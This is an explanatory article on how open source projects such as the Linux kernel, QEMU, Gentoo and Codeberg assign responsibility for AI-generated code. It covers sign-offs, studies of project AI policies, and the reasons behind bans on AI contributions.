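# How open source projects assign accountability for AI-generated contributions

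## How does a change get into an open source project, and who answers for it?

Open source software is software whose authors publish its source code under a licence that lets anyone read, change and share it. The Linux kernel, the core of the Linux operating system, is perhaps the best-known example. Many projects also take changes from outsiders, including people nobody in the project has met. These projects must decide which changes to accept, and they need someone to turn to when one goes wrong. Kernel developers settled on having a named person answer for each change, and many other projects do the same. AI tools that write code make that arrangement less reliable, because the named person may not have written the change or read it closely.

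### One bug fix, from proposal to repair

Suppose a programmer notices that a network driver in the Linux kernel crashes whenever it receives an empty packet. A three-line fix makes the driver check the packet's length before doing anything else with it. This example is invented, but the steps it follows are the kernel's own.

The programmer makes the change in a copy of the code and records it with Git, the tool most kernel developers use to keep track of versions. Each record, called a commit, contains the changed lines and a commit message, which explains the change and stays in the project's history. *Submitting patches*, part of the Linux kernel documentation, asks for a message that describes the problem, its effect on users, and what the change does about it in plain English. Each patch should address only one problem. If an earlier commit introduced the bug, the message should also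 include a "Fixes" line that identifies that commit. Developers use the term "trailers" for labelled lines like this at the end of a message.

The programmer now emails the proposed change, which kernel developers call a patch, to the driver's maintainer, and so becomes the patch's submitter. A maintainer has the authority to review changes to a project and accept or reject them. On a hosting site such as GitHub, the submitter would instead open a pull request, a web page that shows the proposed change and the discussion about it. The difference hardly affects who answers for what.

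The maintainer reads the patch and replies with questions or objections, and anyone else on the mailing list can do the same. The submitter has to respond or risk having the patch ignored. Reviewers tend to look further ahead than submitters. According to the Linux kernel documentation's *Followthrough*, they ask how the new code will affect kernel maintenance five or ten years later.

Once satisfied, the maintainer merges the patch, or accepts it into the project's code. In the kernel this happens in stages. The driver maintainer adds the patch to a separate copy of the kernel. It then passes through the networking maintainers to Linus Torvalds, who created Linux and is the only person who can merge into the main version. The Linux kernel documentation's *How the development process works* reports that Torvalds chose 112 of the more than 9,500 patches in one older release himself. He cannot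 read everything, so he generally trusted the maintainers who sent him the rest, and they had often trusted maintainers below them.

Two months later a user reports that the new check also throws away a rare but valid kind of packet. Developers call this a regression, meaning that something that used to work has stopped working. The file's history shows which commit added the check, and the commit lists the submitter and the maintainers who passed the patch along. Kernel developers customarily look to the submitter first for a fix.

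### What a sign-off certifies

Those names are in the commit because of a lawsuit. In March 2003 the SCO Group, a Utah company, sued IBM, and during the litigation it claimed that Linux included SCO code without permission. Kernel developers had to search mailing-list archives from as far back as 1992 to rebut such claims. Torvalds (2004), in *[RFD] Explicitly documenting patch submission*, proposed that everyone who handled a patch add a line to it, so that developers wouldn't have to do the same search again in ten years.

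He cared more about recording a patch's whole route than about recording its original author. Most patches reached him through maintainers, and when a bug turned up he wanted the maintainer's name, since the author might be a stranger who had long since left. He also pointed out that each person in the chain knows only the next one, so trust passes from person to person. Outside the project, corporate users of Linux thought its procedures for adding code were too informal and too thinly documented, according to the Taipei Times (2004).

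The sign-off is a line that reads "Signed-off-by:" followed by a name and an email address. A person who adds it makes the statement in the Developer Certificate of Origin (DCO). The Linux Foundation's *Developer Certificate of Origin (DCO)* reproduces all four clauses of the statement. The signer certifies that at least one of the first three clauses holds, without having to say which, and accepts the fourth.

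- **(a)** The signer created the contribution, in whole or in part, and has the right to submit it under the open source licence indicated in the file.
- **(b)** The contribution builds on earlier work which, to the best of the signer's knowledge, is under a suitable open source licence, and that licence allows the signer to submit the modified work under the same terms.
- **(c)** Someone else who had certified (a), (b) or (c) gave the contribution directly to the signer, who has not modified it.
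- **(d)** The signer understands that the contribution is public and that a record of it, including the signer's personal details, will remain available indefinitely.

In the driver example, the submitter would rely on clause (a). A maintainer who forwards the patch unchanged relies on (c), and one who tidies a line first relies on (b). Torvalds's 2004 version had only the first three clauses. Version 1.1 added clause (d), which has since proved useful under privacy law.

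Sign-offs are added in sequence, so a reader can follow a patch from its author to the main version. Under *Code provenance*, the rules for the open source machine emulator QEMU, a maintainer who accepts a patch signs only to show that the earlier sign-offs are in order. A maintainer who has also reviewed the code adds a separate "Reviewed-by" trailer.

The name on a contribution has to identify someone. The Linux kernel documentation's *Submitting patches* used to require a real name and forbid pseudonyms. It now asks for a "known identity" and still forbids anonymous patches. When a developer asked whether people who value their privacy could contribute, kernel maintainer Greg Kroah-Hartman replied that those who wish to stay anonymous could not. He thought something must be wrong with code if somebody would not put their name to it.

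Signing takes almost no effort, as Torvalds intended. Git adds the sign-off line automatically if the user types "-s" with the commit command. QEMU's developers publish an editor shortcut that expands four characters into the full line. On GitHub, a bot can block any pull request that lacks a sign-off, but it checks only that the line exists and cannot verify that the signer read the clauses.

The clauses also don't address whether the code works, and they don't mention tests, bugs or security. A submitter could honestly sign a broken patch as long as they had the right to contribute it. Even on provenance, Torvalds claimed only that the sign-off documents a process, not that it proves authorship.

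Some projects ask for a contributor licence agreement (CLA) instead of the DCO, or on top of it. A CLA is a legal agreement between the contributor and the project, whereas the DCO is a one-way statement that grants no licence. Under the DCO, the project receives the contribution on the same terms it offers everyone else. Under the most widely used CLAs, those of the Apache Software Foundation, the contributor grants a copyright licence broader than the project's own, plus a licence to any patents involved. That can let a project change its licence later, which contributors do not always welcome. CLAs vary in their wording, unlike the DCO, as the Linux Foundation's *Contributor License Agreements (CLAs)* warns, so each needs to be read separately. An employee may also need a senior manager's signature. Like the DCO, a CLA of this kind covers only rights, so a project needs another way to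 make sure that a patch works.

### The right to submit, correctness and upkeep

"Accountability" often refers to three separate duties at once. A submitter may have to answer for the right to submit the code, for its correctness, and for its upkeep after the merge. Before AI, projects secured some of these duties much more firmly than others.

Under a written rule, submitters signed off that they had the right to submit their changes. Whatever the sign-off's legal force, they had made a definite statement that anyone could look up.

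There was written guidance on correctness but no equivalent signature, so in practice correctness depended on the submitter's care and the maintainer's reading. Kernel developers tell submitters to make sure that the kernel builds and runs after each patch in a series, and to run a style checker before sending anything, but no trailer certifies that they have done so. A "Tested-by" line records that a named person tried the patch. With a "Reviewed-by" line, the reviewer formally states that they have done a technical review and know of no problem that should keep the patch out. The reviewer expressly does not guarantee that the patch will achieve its purpose or function properly.

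Only custom required contributors to maintain their code after it was merged. The Linux kernel documentation records this custom as advice, saying that the original developer "should continue to take responsibility for the code", but it acknowledges that people can and do forget about code once it is merged. The sanctions are informal. If nobody fixes a regression, the maintainers will almost certainly remove the patch, and they will judge the submitter's next patch on the assumption that the submitter will not be around to maintain it. This works on people who plan to come back, but someone who wants a single change merged and then disappears has little to lose.

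Not every contributor accepts the custom, either. In the forum thread *Rethinking the AI-Tool Use Policy for the agentic era*, an outside contributor to the programming language Mojo argued that ownership lasts until the feature lands, and that "after that we are off the hook." On this view, further help is voluntary. The contributor's example was a short, very simple file that the maintainers had needed to edit several times since its author contributed it. I suspect many projects worked this way in practice, whatever their guides advised.

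### What AI changed

Before AI, projects seldom had to ask submitters to prove that they understood their own patches, because the work of writing a patch was itself some evidence of understanding. To fix the driver, a person had to find the fault, understand enough of the surrounding code to change it safely, and learn how the project wanted patches sent. GitHub's *Welcome to the Eternal September of open source*, a post from February 2026, says this effort filtered for engagement but never guaranteed quality. Abigail Cabunoc Mayes, also of GitHub, lists clean code, fast turnaround and the ability to handle complexity as signs that maintainers used to read. Each suggested that someone had put in time, but AI can now produce all of them in seconds.

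The filter was never perfect. It kept out people with something to offer, which is why many projects worked to loosen it, and it let through submissions that maintainers didn't want. Maintainers were complaining about large numbers of automated scanner reports long before language models, and kernel developers have long discouraged newcomers from sending trivial spelling fixes. Unwanted submissions are not new, but the problem is now much larger. Maintainers of Kyverno, a tool for enforcing rules on computing clusters, received 20 pull requests in 15 minutes, according to a March 2026 post published by the CNCF, the foundation that hosts the project. Somebody still had to read and understand each one, and judge whether it was correct and secure and how much long-term work it would create.

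Cabunoc Mayes describes a case in which a maintainer receives a polished pull request, spends 45 minutes on a careful and encouraging reply, and then hears nothing or learns that the submitter cannot explain the change. Saffron (2025), a maintainer of the forum software Discourse, writes in *your vibe coded slop pr is not welcome* that AI-generated pull requests take seconds to create and hours to review.

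Baltes, Cheong and Treude (2026) argue in *AI Slop and the Software Commons* that better models will not close this gap as long as a person has to check any part of each contribution. If better tools halve the time per review but submissions triple, total review time rises by about half. Submitters do almost none of this work, which is why Baltes and colleagues treat reviewers' time as a commons, a shared resource that each user has reason to overuse. Experience at curl, a widely used data-transfer tool, fits the argument. By October 2026 its maintainer, Daniel Stenberg, was reporting that invented security reports had largely disappeared, but that accurate AI-assisted ones still came in high volume and often ran to hundreds of lines.

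A project could reduce its maintainers' reviewing work by letting software review and merge changes unaided, but then no person would have checked the code. Baltes and colleagues would allow tools to act alone only where a project has measured their error rate and found it acceptable.

Reviewers have begun to ask directly for evidence that someone understands a change, which the effort of writing it used to signal. *Who Pays the Review Cost?* (Rahman, Alam and colleagues, 2026) asked 239 people with experience of code review how likely they would be to accept a change without further explanation if it had passed its automated tests. For refactoring, which reorganises code without changing what it does, 52.3% were likely to accept a human-written change and 19.7% an AI-written one. The true effect of authorship is probably smaller than this gap, since the AI question always came second and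 specifically mentioned human explanation. Still, respondents clearly did not treat passing tests as a substitute for a person who understood the change.

In the same survey, 41.8% said that before reviewing an AI-written pull request they wanted evidence that a known human would maintain the code. These respondents treat upkeep as a condition of review rather than a courtesy after the merge, though the sample was not random and people do not always do what they say in surveys. Kernel developers have moved in a similar direction on correctness. Under the Linux kernel documentation's *AI Coding Assistants*, only a human can certify the DCO, and that human takes full responsibility for the contribution.

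### Autocomplete, supervised agents and autonomous agents

How much a submitter can know about a patch depends on how the AI contributed to it. *Threat Landscape of Vibe Coding and the Road to Secure Autonomy* (Jha, Anand and colleagues, 2026) grades coding tools by which actions they may take without a person's approval.

An autocomplete tool suggests the next few words or lines, and the programmer accepts or rejects each suggestion before it enters the file. The programmer is still more or less writing the patch, and maintainers can infer about as much from a sign-off as they could before.

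A supervised coding agent can run commands, execute tests and install other software while a person follows the session and approves individual commands or the riskier steps. A submitter who approved every step may still be unable to explain the result, because approving commands doesn't require understanding the final code.

An autonomous agent plans, writes, tests and submits a change without a person approving each step. In the most independent arrangement, it also picks its own tasks, and people only set policies and handle exceptions. A person may judge the finished pull request, but in an open source project that person can easily be the maintainer, who is then the first human to read the code.

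These grades describe a way of working, so the product's name is little help in assigning one. The same agent may propose edits for approval in one session and run unattended in the next. *Collaborator or Assistant?* (2026) therefore classifies pull requests by who initiated them and who approved them. A maintainer looking at the driver fix would often know neither. Rahman and colleagues note that reviewers rarely know how each line was produced and infer it from the description, the tests, the commit history and how the submitter answers questions.

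## What rules on AI have projects adopted, and how common is each?

Because reviewers can rarely tell how someone produced a patch, some projects now have written rules on when contributors may use AI and what they must do if they use it. Most of these rules allow AI-written code with conditions, while a minority ban it outright. Most popular projects still seem to have no written rule.

### Finding and classifying 281 policies

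Hora, Robbes and Zacchiroli (2026), in *We Permit the Use of AI, but [...]*, measured how common each kind of rule is. They began with the 2,000 most-starred repositories on GitHub that met a minimum level of activity. A repository holds a project's code online. Users star the repositories they like, so researchers treat stars as a rough measure of popularity.

The researchers looked for AI policies in dedicated files with names such as AI_POLICY.md, in general guidelines for contributors, and in the configuration files that coding agents read for instructions. Most of the policies were in the general guidelines. A keyword search found 317 guidelines that mentioned AI, and the researchers read them all and discarded those with no rules for contributors, which left 228. Across all three types of file, they found policies in 245 repositories. They then added 36 well-known projects and organisations,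 including the Linux kernel and the Apache Software Foundation, for a total of 281.

About 12% of the popular repositories had a policy that the search found. The true share is probably somewhat higher, since a project may keep its rules on a website or word them in a way the search missed. The study's percentages for each rule are shares of policies, not projects. For example, 42 of the 281 policies (14.9%) forbid AI-written code. Even if all 42 came from the 2,000 popular repositories, only about 2% of those repositories would have a ban.

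Each researcher classified a third of the policies on six points: AI in code, AI in communication, AI in bug and security reports, disclosure, human involvement, and accountability. As a check, two of them separately classified the same 30 policies and agreed on 162 of 180 labels, or 90%. This is only somewhat reassuring, because the figure isn't adjusted for agreement by chance, which is likely when the right label is often "none".

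### Permission with conditions

Nearly all the policies cover code, but many don't cover contributors' other uses of AI. The table shows how many of the 281 policies take each position.

| Use of AI in | Permit or encourage | Forbid | No guidance |
|---|---|---|---|
| Code | 234 (83.3%) | 42 (14.9%) | 5 (1.8%) |
| Communication | 41 (14.6%) | 78 (27.8%) | 162 (57.7%) |
| Issues, bugs and security reports | 47 (16.7%) | 41 (14.6%) | 193 (68.7%) |

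For code, 214 policies permit AI and only 20 encourage it. Fifteen forbid AI in contributions of any kind.

Maintainers are stricter about conversation than about code. Of the policies that address communication, about two-thirds forbid AI-written comments and discussion. *You can contribute if you* (Robles and German, 2026) describes a similar pattern with bug reports. The maintainers of NumPy, SciPy and Matplotlib, three widely used Python libraries, accept AI-written code if the submitter discloses it, but not AI-written bug reports. The paper's explanation is that tests can help separate working code from broken code, whereas a report of a nonexistent bug looks real until somebody spends time trying to reproduce it.

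Hora and colleagues classified 189 policies (67.3%) as requiring a high level of human involvement, meaning that submitters must review, understand or test the AI's output, or do something comparable. Nine policies require less involvement, and the remaining 83 give no guidance.

Fewer policies assign accountability than tell submitters to check AI output. In 122 policies (43.4%), maintainers state that the human submitter is responsible for the contribution. The other 159 (56.6%) don't mention accountability, and no policy in the study states that it is not required. Projects that don't mention it may still hold submitters responsible. They may already require a sign-off, or their maintainers may think the responsibility too obvious to write down.

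The policies in the 43.4% also assign different duties. The researchers counted any policy that used terms such as "accountability", "ownership" or "responsibility", whether the maintainers meant the right to submit the code, its correctness or its later repair. The maintainers of Mastodon, a social network software project, call the human contributor "the sole party responsible" without saying for what. The policy of Streamlit, a tool for building data apps, is more specific and makes submitters responsible for a change's correctness, scope, testing and maintainability, as quoted in *AI Policy, Disclosure, and Human in the Loop* (Hora and Robbes, 2026).

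Almost half of the policies (137, or 48.8%) require submitters to disclose AI use, while 13 (4.6%) explicitly don't require it and 131 give no guidance. Maintainers who specify where to disclose it usually choose the pull request description (68 of 105 mentions, or 64.7%) or the commit message (28, or 26.7%). Because some policies name two places, at least 32 of the 137 that require disclosure don't specify where it should go.

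Projects also differ on what a submitter should disclose. Hora and colleagues counted 122 stated requirements:

- a description of how the submitter used AI: 56 (46%)
- the name of the tool: 40 (32.8%)
- the extent of AI use: 16 (13%)
- the model version: 9 (7.4%)
- the AI-generated code itself: 1 (0.8%)

Maintainers don't even agree on which label to use. Those of Kafka, a system for streaming data between programs, suggest a "Co-authored-by" trailer for AI tools, but RustPython's maintainers, who develop a version of Python written in Rust, forbid it.

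Policies cover different topics, so a contributor who works on several projects can't rely on one set of habits. The most common combination, found in 35 policies, is code, human involvement, disclosure and accountability. The next most common, found in 29, is code alone. Only 26 policies cover all six topics.

### Penalties and revisions

Many maintainers also write down what they will do about AI slop, their term for low-value AI-generated submissions that cost more to review than they are worth. Hora and colleagues found 188 such countermeasures, of ten kinds:

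| Countermeasure | Count | Share of countermeasures |
|---|---|---|
| Close the pull request with little or no review | 91 | 48.4% |
| Ban or block the user | 39 | 20.8% |
| Disallow autonomous agents | 26 | 13.8% |
| Restrict new or outside contributors | 9 | 4.8% |
| Require approval before a pull request | 6 | 3.2% |
| Add instructions for agents to read | 4 | 2.1% |
| Label the pull request | 4 | 2.1% |
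| Limit the number of pull requests | 3 | 1.6% |
| Stop accepting pull requests | 3 | 1.6% |
| Publicly denounce the user | 3 | 1.6% |

At most 91 of the 281 policies, about a third, include a threat to close suspect pull requests unread, so the first row does not mean that half of all projects do this. At most 26, fewer than one in ten, ban autonomous agents.

A threat in a policy is also weak evidence of what maintainers do. The researchers read the rules without checking whether anyone had enforced them, and they leave to future work whether maintainers and contributors follow them. A 2019 study by Elazhary and colleagues, which they cite, gives some reason to doubt it, since it found that most projects deviate from their written contribution process.

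AI policies may have some effect. Chen, Zimmermann and Trinkenreich studied 385 of them and, according to Rahman and colleagues, found that adopting one was associated with more disclosure of AI use and richer discussion during review. This doesn't establish that the policies caused the change, because maintainers who write one may already be paying closer attention to AI.

Hora and colleagues tracked 92 dedicated AI policy files from the 10,000 most popular repositories to see how the rules develop. Eight date from 2025 and 84 from 2026. These dates make the rules look at least slightly newer than they are, because maintainers sometimes move an existing policy into its own file.

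Even so, maintainers had already revised 51% of the files at least once. The revised policies grew from a median of 45 lines to 50. In most cases the commit messages gave no clear reason for the change, but 31 did:

- better quality controls: 8
- clearer disclosure rules: 7
- human accountability: 5
- making the policy easier to find: 5
- restricting AI use: 3
- covering more activities: 3

*The Generative AI Policy Landscape in Open Source*, a survey by the technology analyst firm RedMonk, dates the first policies to 2023 and shows adoption speeding up each year. By April 2026 the survey covered 86 organisations and had found 72 formal policies, only a handful of which dealt with autonomous agents. By June RedMonk had added a section on projects that had closed or restricted public pull requests.

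RedMonk's list began with 32 organisations and grew largely through tips from readers, so its coverage of the early years may be incomplete. The acceleration is still consistent with the dates of the policy files.

### How the choice of projects changes the answer

How common bans appear to be depends on where researchers look. In their smaller study from May 2026, Hora and Robbes found 118 policies among 1,000 popular repositories. Of these policies, 78% allowed AI-assisted contributions and 22% discouraged them. Disclosure was mandatory in 51%, and 74% required a human in the loop, meaning that a person must review and understand AI output before submitting it.

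Hora and colleagues compare the earlier 78% with their own 83.3% and see no sign that projects are becoming more restrictive. The comparison is weak evidence because the later sample reached further down the popularity ranking and included 36 projects and organisations that the researchers had added by hand.

The two studies also used different categories. The earlier study had a category for policies that "discourage" AI, which included Mastodon, whose maintainers wrote only that they "generally do not encourage" AI-assisted contributions. The later one classified policies by whether they forbid AI. The first study classed 51% of policies as welcoming AI, while the second classed 7.1% as encouraging it. Maintainers' views are unlikely to have changed that much in a few months, so the difference is probably due mostly to the labels.

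Robles and German show more directly how much the sample affects the results. They combined the 118 policies with a list of 106 projects that volunteers had compiled, which left 209 projects after they removed duplicates. In the popularity-based sample, 69% of policies allowed AI, while 36% in the volunteers' list prohibited it.

Neither source represents open source as a whole, and Robles and German didn't set out to estimate how common each position is. A popularity ranking favours large, visible projects, whose maintainers probably receive more unsolicited pull requests than most. A list compiled by people interested in AI policies may attract projects with strong views.

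GitHub rankings also miss projects hosted elsewhere, some of which are hostile to AI. Zig, a programming language with a complete ban on AI, has moved to a different host and is in the count of 281 only because the researchers added it by hand. Smaller projects and communities that work in languages other than English are even harder to find, and nobody knows whether their rules are similar.

### Three ways of framing the problem

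Projects under similar pressure choose different rules, and a count of permissions and bans doesn't explain why. Yang, He and Zhou (2026), in *To Ban or not to Ban?*, looked for the reasoning behind the rules of 67 projects, which include both repositories and wider communities such as foundations. They screened the 800 most-starred repositories, found 37 with explicit rules on AI, then followed links and discussions to 30 more projects. The policies date from February 2026 or earlier. The researchers sorted the projects into three orientations, according to what the maintainers seem to think the problem is.

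The maintainers of 14 projects (20.9%) try to prohibit AI output that they believe carries a risk ordinary review can't remove. For example, developers of the operating system NetBSD presume that AI-generated code is "tainted" because its copyright status is uncertain, and nobody may commit it without prior written approval from the core team.

The largest group, 40 projects (59.7%), accepts AI-assisted work under special conditions and holds a person accountable for it. Contributors to llama.cpp, a program for running language models on one's own hardware, may use AI only to assist their own work and must disclose every use.

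Maintainers in the remaining 13 projects (19.4%) put quality first and apply the same standards to every contribution, however the submitter produced it. At curl, submitters have the same duties on licensing and quality whether or not they used AI.

The last two groups differ in whether AI gets rules of its own, which isn't always clear. Two researchers classified the projects independently and reached a Cohen's kappa of 0.742, where 0 is chance agreement and 1 is perfect agreement. They disagreed mostly about which of these two groups a project belonged in. Twenty-three of the 67 projects also mixed two orientations, so the counts are approximate.

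Yang and colleagues found that, of the 40 projects that accept AI under special conditions, 43% also ban some contributions outright, such as fully generated pull requests or unverified security reports. A project that a survey counts as permitting AI-written code may therefore still reject some of it.

### What foundations leave to their projects

A foundation provides legal and organisational support to many projects, each with its own maintainers. All the bans named in RedMonk's survey belong to individual projects. They began among low-level system projects such as Gentoo, NetBSD and QEMU, then spread to others such as the image editor GIMP and the code-hosting software Forgejo. The Apache, Linux and OpenInfra foundations all permit AI-generated code, but they differ in how much they let their projects decide. A count of policies may include each foundation's policy only once, however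 many projects it covers.

The Apache Software Foundation's *ASF Generative Tooling Guidance* deals mainly with rights. Contributors may submit AI-generated code if the tool's terms let them license the output to the foundation. They must also make sure that the output contains no one else's material, that they have permission to use any it does contain, or that the output can't be copyrighted. The foundation doesn't keep a list of approved tools. It recommends naming the tool in the commit message but doesn't require it.

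Each Apache project's management committee can choose its own disclosure convention or have none, so contributors would have to check what their project's maintainers want. The Apache Software Foundation's *Policy recommendations for AI-assisted contributions*, an unofficial draft, lets projects "adopt, adapt, or ignore" its advice. It recommends reserving "Co-authored-by" for humans, although the official guidance offers that trailer as a way to name an AI tool.

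The Linux Foundation's *Guidance Regarding Use of Generative AI Tools for Open Source Software Development* leaves more open. Contributors must check that the tool's terms don't conflict with the project's licence or policies. They must also have permission for any third-party material in the output and give notice of it. Reviewers should treat AI-generated code like any other code. The guidance has no general requirement to disclose AI use and no specific requirement that contributors understand what the AI wrote. Projects may write their own rules on these points, as the Linux kernel's developers have done.

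The OpenInfra Foundation, which hosts the cloud software OpenStack, sets more of the rules centrally. Its *AI policy*, revised in September 2026, requires every contribution to have a human author who understands it, stands behind it and signs it off. When AI has materially shaped a change, the submitter must record this with a label in the commit message. The foundation bans autonomous submissions without an identifiable, accountable person, but it allows documented automated processes, such as release tools, if a person or team takes responsibility for them. Projects can still add their own requirements for contributors to meet before submitting a change for review.

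The OpenInfra Foundation also gives the sign-off a broader meaning than the DCO, which covers only the right to contribute. Under OpenInfra's policy, signing off means that a human takes responsibility for everything in the commit, including any AI-generated parts.

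## Why do some projects refuse AI-written code, and have the bans lasted?

The OpenInfra Foundation requires a person to sign for all AI-written code. Maintainers who ban such code either doubt that anyone can honestly sign for it or object to AI for unrelated reasons. Their reasons probably affect how long a ban lasts. Doubts about quality may fade as the tools improve, but objections to how companies build the tools are less likely to fade.

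### What the bans rest on

Some maintainers doubt that they may lawfully use AI output. Large language models (LLMs), the systems behind today's coding tools, learn from existing code and may reproduce pieces of it. Projects normally treat a signed patch as legally clean unless somebody has a reason to think otherwise, but NetBSD's developers have a rule that presumes AI output is tainted.

Gentoo, a Linux distribution, has a broader ban. Its council voted unanimously on 14 April 2024 to forbid "any content that has been created with the assistance of" AI language tools (Górny, 2024, *AI policy approved*). Michał Górny, who proposed the ban, gave three reasons, according to heise online's *Gentoo Linux bans AI code*. He thought that models trained on copyrighted material were likely to produce code that Gentoo could not legally use. He accepted that LLMs could help people who know what they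 are doing, but because the models are "really good at producing plausible-looking nonsense," he didn't trust every contributor to use them well. He also objected to the industry's energy use, its treatment of IT workers, and the spam and fraud that AI makes easier.

One critic on Gentoo's forum replied that people also copy code from the question-and-answer site Stack Overflow without understanding it, and asked whether Gentoo should ban that too. The comparison is fair when it comes to understanding but weaker for provenance, since someone who copies from Stack Overflow can say where the code came from.

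Gentoo's ban covers contributions to Gentoo but not the programs it packages from other projects. Developers of those programs may use AI, so Gentoo's users may still run plenty of AI-written code. The council can reconsider the ban if someone makes the case for a tool that raises no copyright, ethical or quality concerns, so better code alone would not be enough.

Zig's maintainers refuse all LLM text, including bug reports and comments. In a complaint quoted by Yang and colleagues, they wrote that a GitHub feature that drafts bug reports with Copilot, the company's AI assistant, turned a user's "simple explanation of a bug" into a long monologue with "added false information". A maintainer has to read all of that before looking at any code, which may be why they didn't limit the ban to code. Flathub, an app store for Linux, also changed its policy to protect reviewers' time. *Codeberg members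 vote to ban AI-generated code* (Sneddon, 2026) reports that its volunteers were overwhelmed by automated submissions of throwaway projects.

Another argument for bans is that contributors should develop their own skills. Fossia's *Switching to Codeberg* explains a small project's ban, which its developers modelled on Zig's. They think that sharpening their own skills matters more than "staying surface-level by using AI", and that people grow by leaving their comfort zone under good mentorship. This growth can also benefit the project. Bennée (2026), in *Bugpocalypse, or reporting bugs in an AI age*, observes that some people who send QEMU a small fix stay and take on bigger jobs, and that QEMU sustains its developer community this way. Bennée doesn't argue for a ban, but a project may not gain a lasting contributor from a small fix if a model wrote it.

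### Two code hosts with bans of their own

Codeberg and SourceHut host other people's projects, so their rules determine which projects may use their services. Codeberg is a nonprofit alternative to GitHub, and the members of the association behind it vote on major questions. In July 2026 they voted 358 to 144, with 14 abstentions, to change the terms of use. About half of the active members took part. Sneddon reports that the new terms prohibit projects that "mostly consist of code written by" generative AI.

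Cost was a large part of the case. Codeberg's *Protecting our FLOSS commons from LLMs* describes AI-built projects with one developer and almost no users that consume as many resources as some of the largest community projects on the service. The price of one type of storage drive has also risen from €700 to €3,700, which Codeberg blames largely on AI companies. Codeberg also thinks that AI damages trust between contributors, and it objects to "license laundering", in which a model reproduces code without its original conditions, such as a requirement that modified versions stay under the same licence.

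In practice, Codeberg's rule is much narrower than Gentoo's. It is unlikely to affect projects with an active community or a substantial history from before LLMs, or maintainers who have accepted some AI-written patches from others. Codeberg will probably tolerate small experiments, but it no longer welcomes projects created by autonomous agents or written and maintained with heavy use of LLMs. Its guidelines also cover users who send AI-written contributions to projects that forbid them, so Codeberg may now help the projects it hosts enforce their bans.

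Armin Ronacher, who created the web framework Flask, accepts in *Codeberg Divides* (2026) that Codeberg may set its own rules, but he wants a code host to be predictable and reasonably neutral towards the software it stores. He argues that a democratic host without a clear constitution can be worse at this than a corporation. The criticism has some force, because Codeberg calls its guidelines early and informal, and developers can't easily tell when a project becomes "mostly" AI-written.

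SourceHut's staff chose a stricter rule a month later, after consulting their users. SourceHut (2026) prohibits software that facilitates the use of LLMs and original content written with LLMs, including emails and bug reports. The terms took effect for new projects on 10 September. Existing projects may stay if their future development follows the rule.

The staff mention wasted computing resources but describe their reasons as mainly political and ethical. Their biggest concern is the climate. They acknowledge that LLMs find real bugs and that many programmers report good results, but they think the harm to society outweighs the benefits, and better code would not change that conclusion.

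Even so, users may ask an LLM questions or have it review their work in private, as long as they write the code themselves. They may also keep copies of projects with looser rules, such as the Linux kernel.

### QEMU's ban and the DCO

QEMU's ban rested almost entirely on provenance. The project's developers argued about each revision on a public mailing list. Daniel Berrangé drafted the rule, but nobody merged it for more than a year. Armbruster (2025), who revived the proposal, wrote in *docs* that Berrangé worried he had gone too far in interpreting the DCO. Stefan Hajnoczi merged the rule in June 2025.

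Berrangé argued that QEMU's silence on AI-generated code amounted to tacit acceptance, since everyone knew the tools existed. He described himself as "anti-risk" rather than against AI. He thought a contributor could not credibly certify clause (b) or (c) of the DCO for a patch that included AI output.

Clause (b) requires the signer to believe that any earlier work the patch is based on is suitably licensed, but someone who submits a model's output usually can't say which earlier work it draws on, if any. Clause (c) requires certification by another person, which a model cannot provide.

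In the final text of QEMU's policy, Armbruster dropped the claim that compliance was impossible. The policy instead stated that nobody could say clearly how a contributor would comply, and that the project would not accept the legal risk.

The policy doesn't discuss clause (a), which covers contributions the signer created at least in part. A submitter might prefer that clause, especially after heavily editing the AI output, but they would still have to certify that they had the right to submit all of the code, which was the point in doubt.

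Maintainers were to decline any contribution they knew or suspected contained AI output. Contributors could still use AI for research or debugging if they kept its output out of the patch. The developers expected from the start to revise the rule. Berrangé wrote in *docs* that it was "best to start strict and safe, then relax."

### The exceptions that nobody used

The 2025 policy allowed exceptions, but a contributor had to show that the licence and copyright status of a tool's output was clear, given the model and its training. Few contributors could have done this for a commercial model, because they could not inspect its training data.

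In September 2025 Paolo Bonzini, a QEMU developer at the software company Red Hat, tried to make exceptions more realistic. In *docs/code-provenance*, Bonzini (2025) described the process as a friendly discussion. Contributors would explain what they wanted to use AI for, and the project would try to agree on why they could credibly claim to meet the DCO. Bonzini added that exceptions "do not 'solve the AI copyright problem'". By granting one, QEMU's developers would say only that a reasonable contributor could make that claim and that they were comfortable with the argument.

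Bonzini also proposed a standing exception for changes with "limited creative content", where the creative part is deciding what to change and the rest is mechanical. The developers did not add it to the policy, where they had promised to list any exceptions. As of late May 2026, the policy listed none.

### The proposal of May 2026

Bonzini (2026), in *docs/devel*, then proposed replacing the ban altogether. Drawing largely on a message by another developer, Kevin Wolf, he argued that a complete ban had been easy to maintain while LLM output was rarely usable, but was harder to justify now that the tools had improved.

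Bonzini thought the legal question remained, since models might still reproduce copyrighted code unnoticed. But the risk seemed smaller to him because projects that accepted AI-assisted work had so far avoided serious legal trouble, and organisations such as Red Hat had judged the risk acceptable. This is fairly weak evidence. Copied code can go unnoticed for years, and Bonzini pointed out that a community of individual developers lacks a company's legal backing.

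He also rejected the usual answer that a careful person will catch the problem. On copied code, he wrote that "attentiveness and oversight are not a practical way to address this." A submitter can test whether a patch works, but can't recognise a function from a project they have never seen. Bonzini therefore wanted to allow AI only where QEMU could easily remove the code later:

- mechanical changes, such as moving a field from one data structure to another, though he preferred that people use a conventional tool if one could do the job
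- bug fixes of up to 20 lines, not counting tests, which the submitter must understand and explain
- documentation and code comments, with strict fact-checking by the submitter
- tests, if the submitter has confirmed that each one checks the intended behaviour and that a test for a past bug fails without the fix

The limits would also protect reviewers, who, as Bonzini noted, can no longer assume that the submitter has thought through every line.

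He proposed disclosing AI use in an "AI-used-for" trailer, placed just before the sign-off. Submitters would list one or more of "code", "tests", "docs" and "research", with an optional explanation, as in "AI-used-for: code (refactoring)". The trailer was meant to guide reviewers and remind submitters of their obligations under the DCO. Submitters would not have to name the model, and they would omit the trailer if they had used AI only for autocomplete or to review a finished patch. They would still take responsibility for the whole patch by signing off.

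### Who may make an exception?

Under the proposal, a submitter could ask the relevant maintainer before sending a large AI-generated change or anything else outside the four categories. Peter Maydell, another QEMU developer, objected that this fitted only one of the two reasons for having limits. If the limits exist because AI patches are too much work to review, a maintainer willing to do that work can reasonably make an exception. But if the aim is to limit the damage when the project has to remove tainted code, he argued, the whole project should stick to the limits, because one maintainer's mistake could have consequences well beyond their own part of the code.

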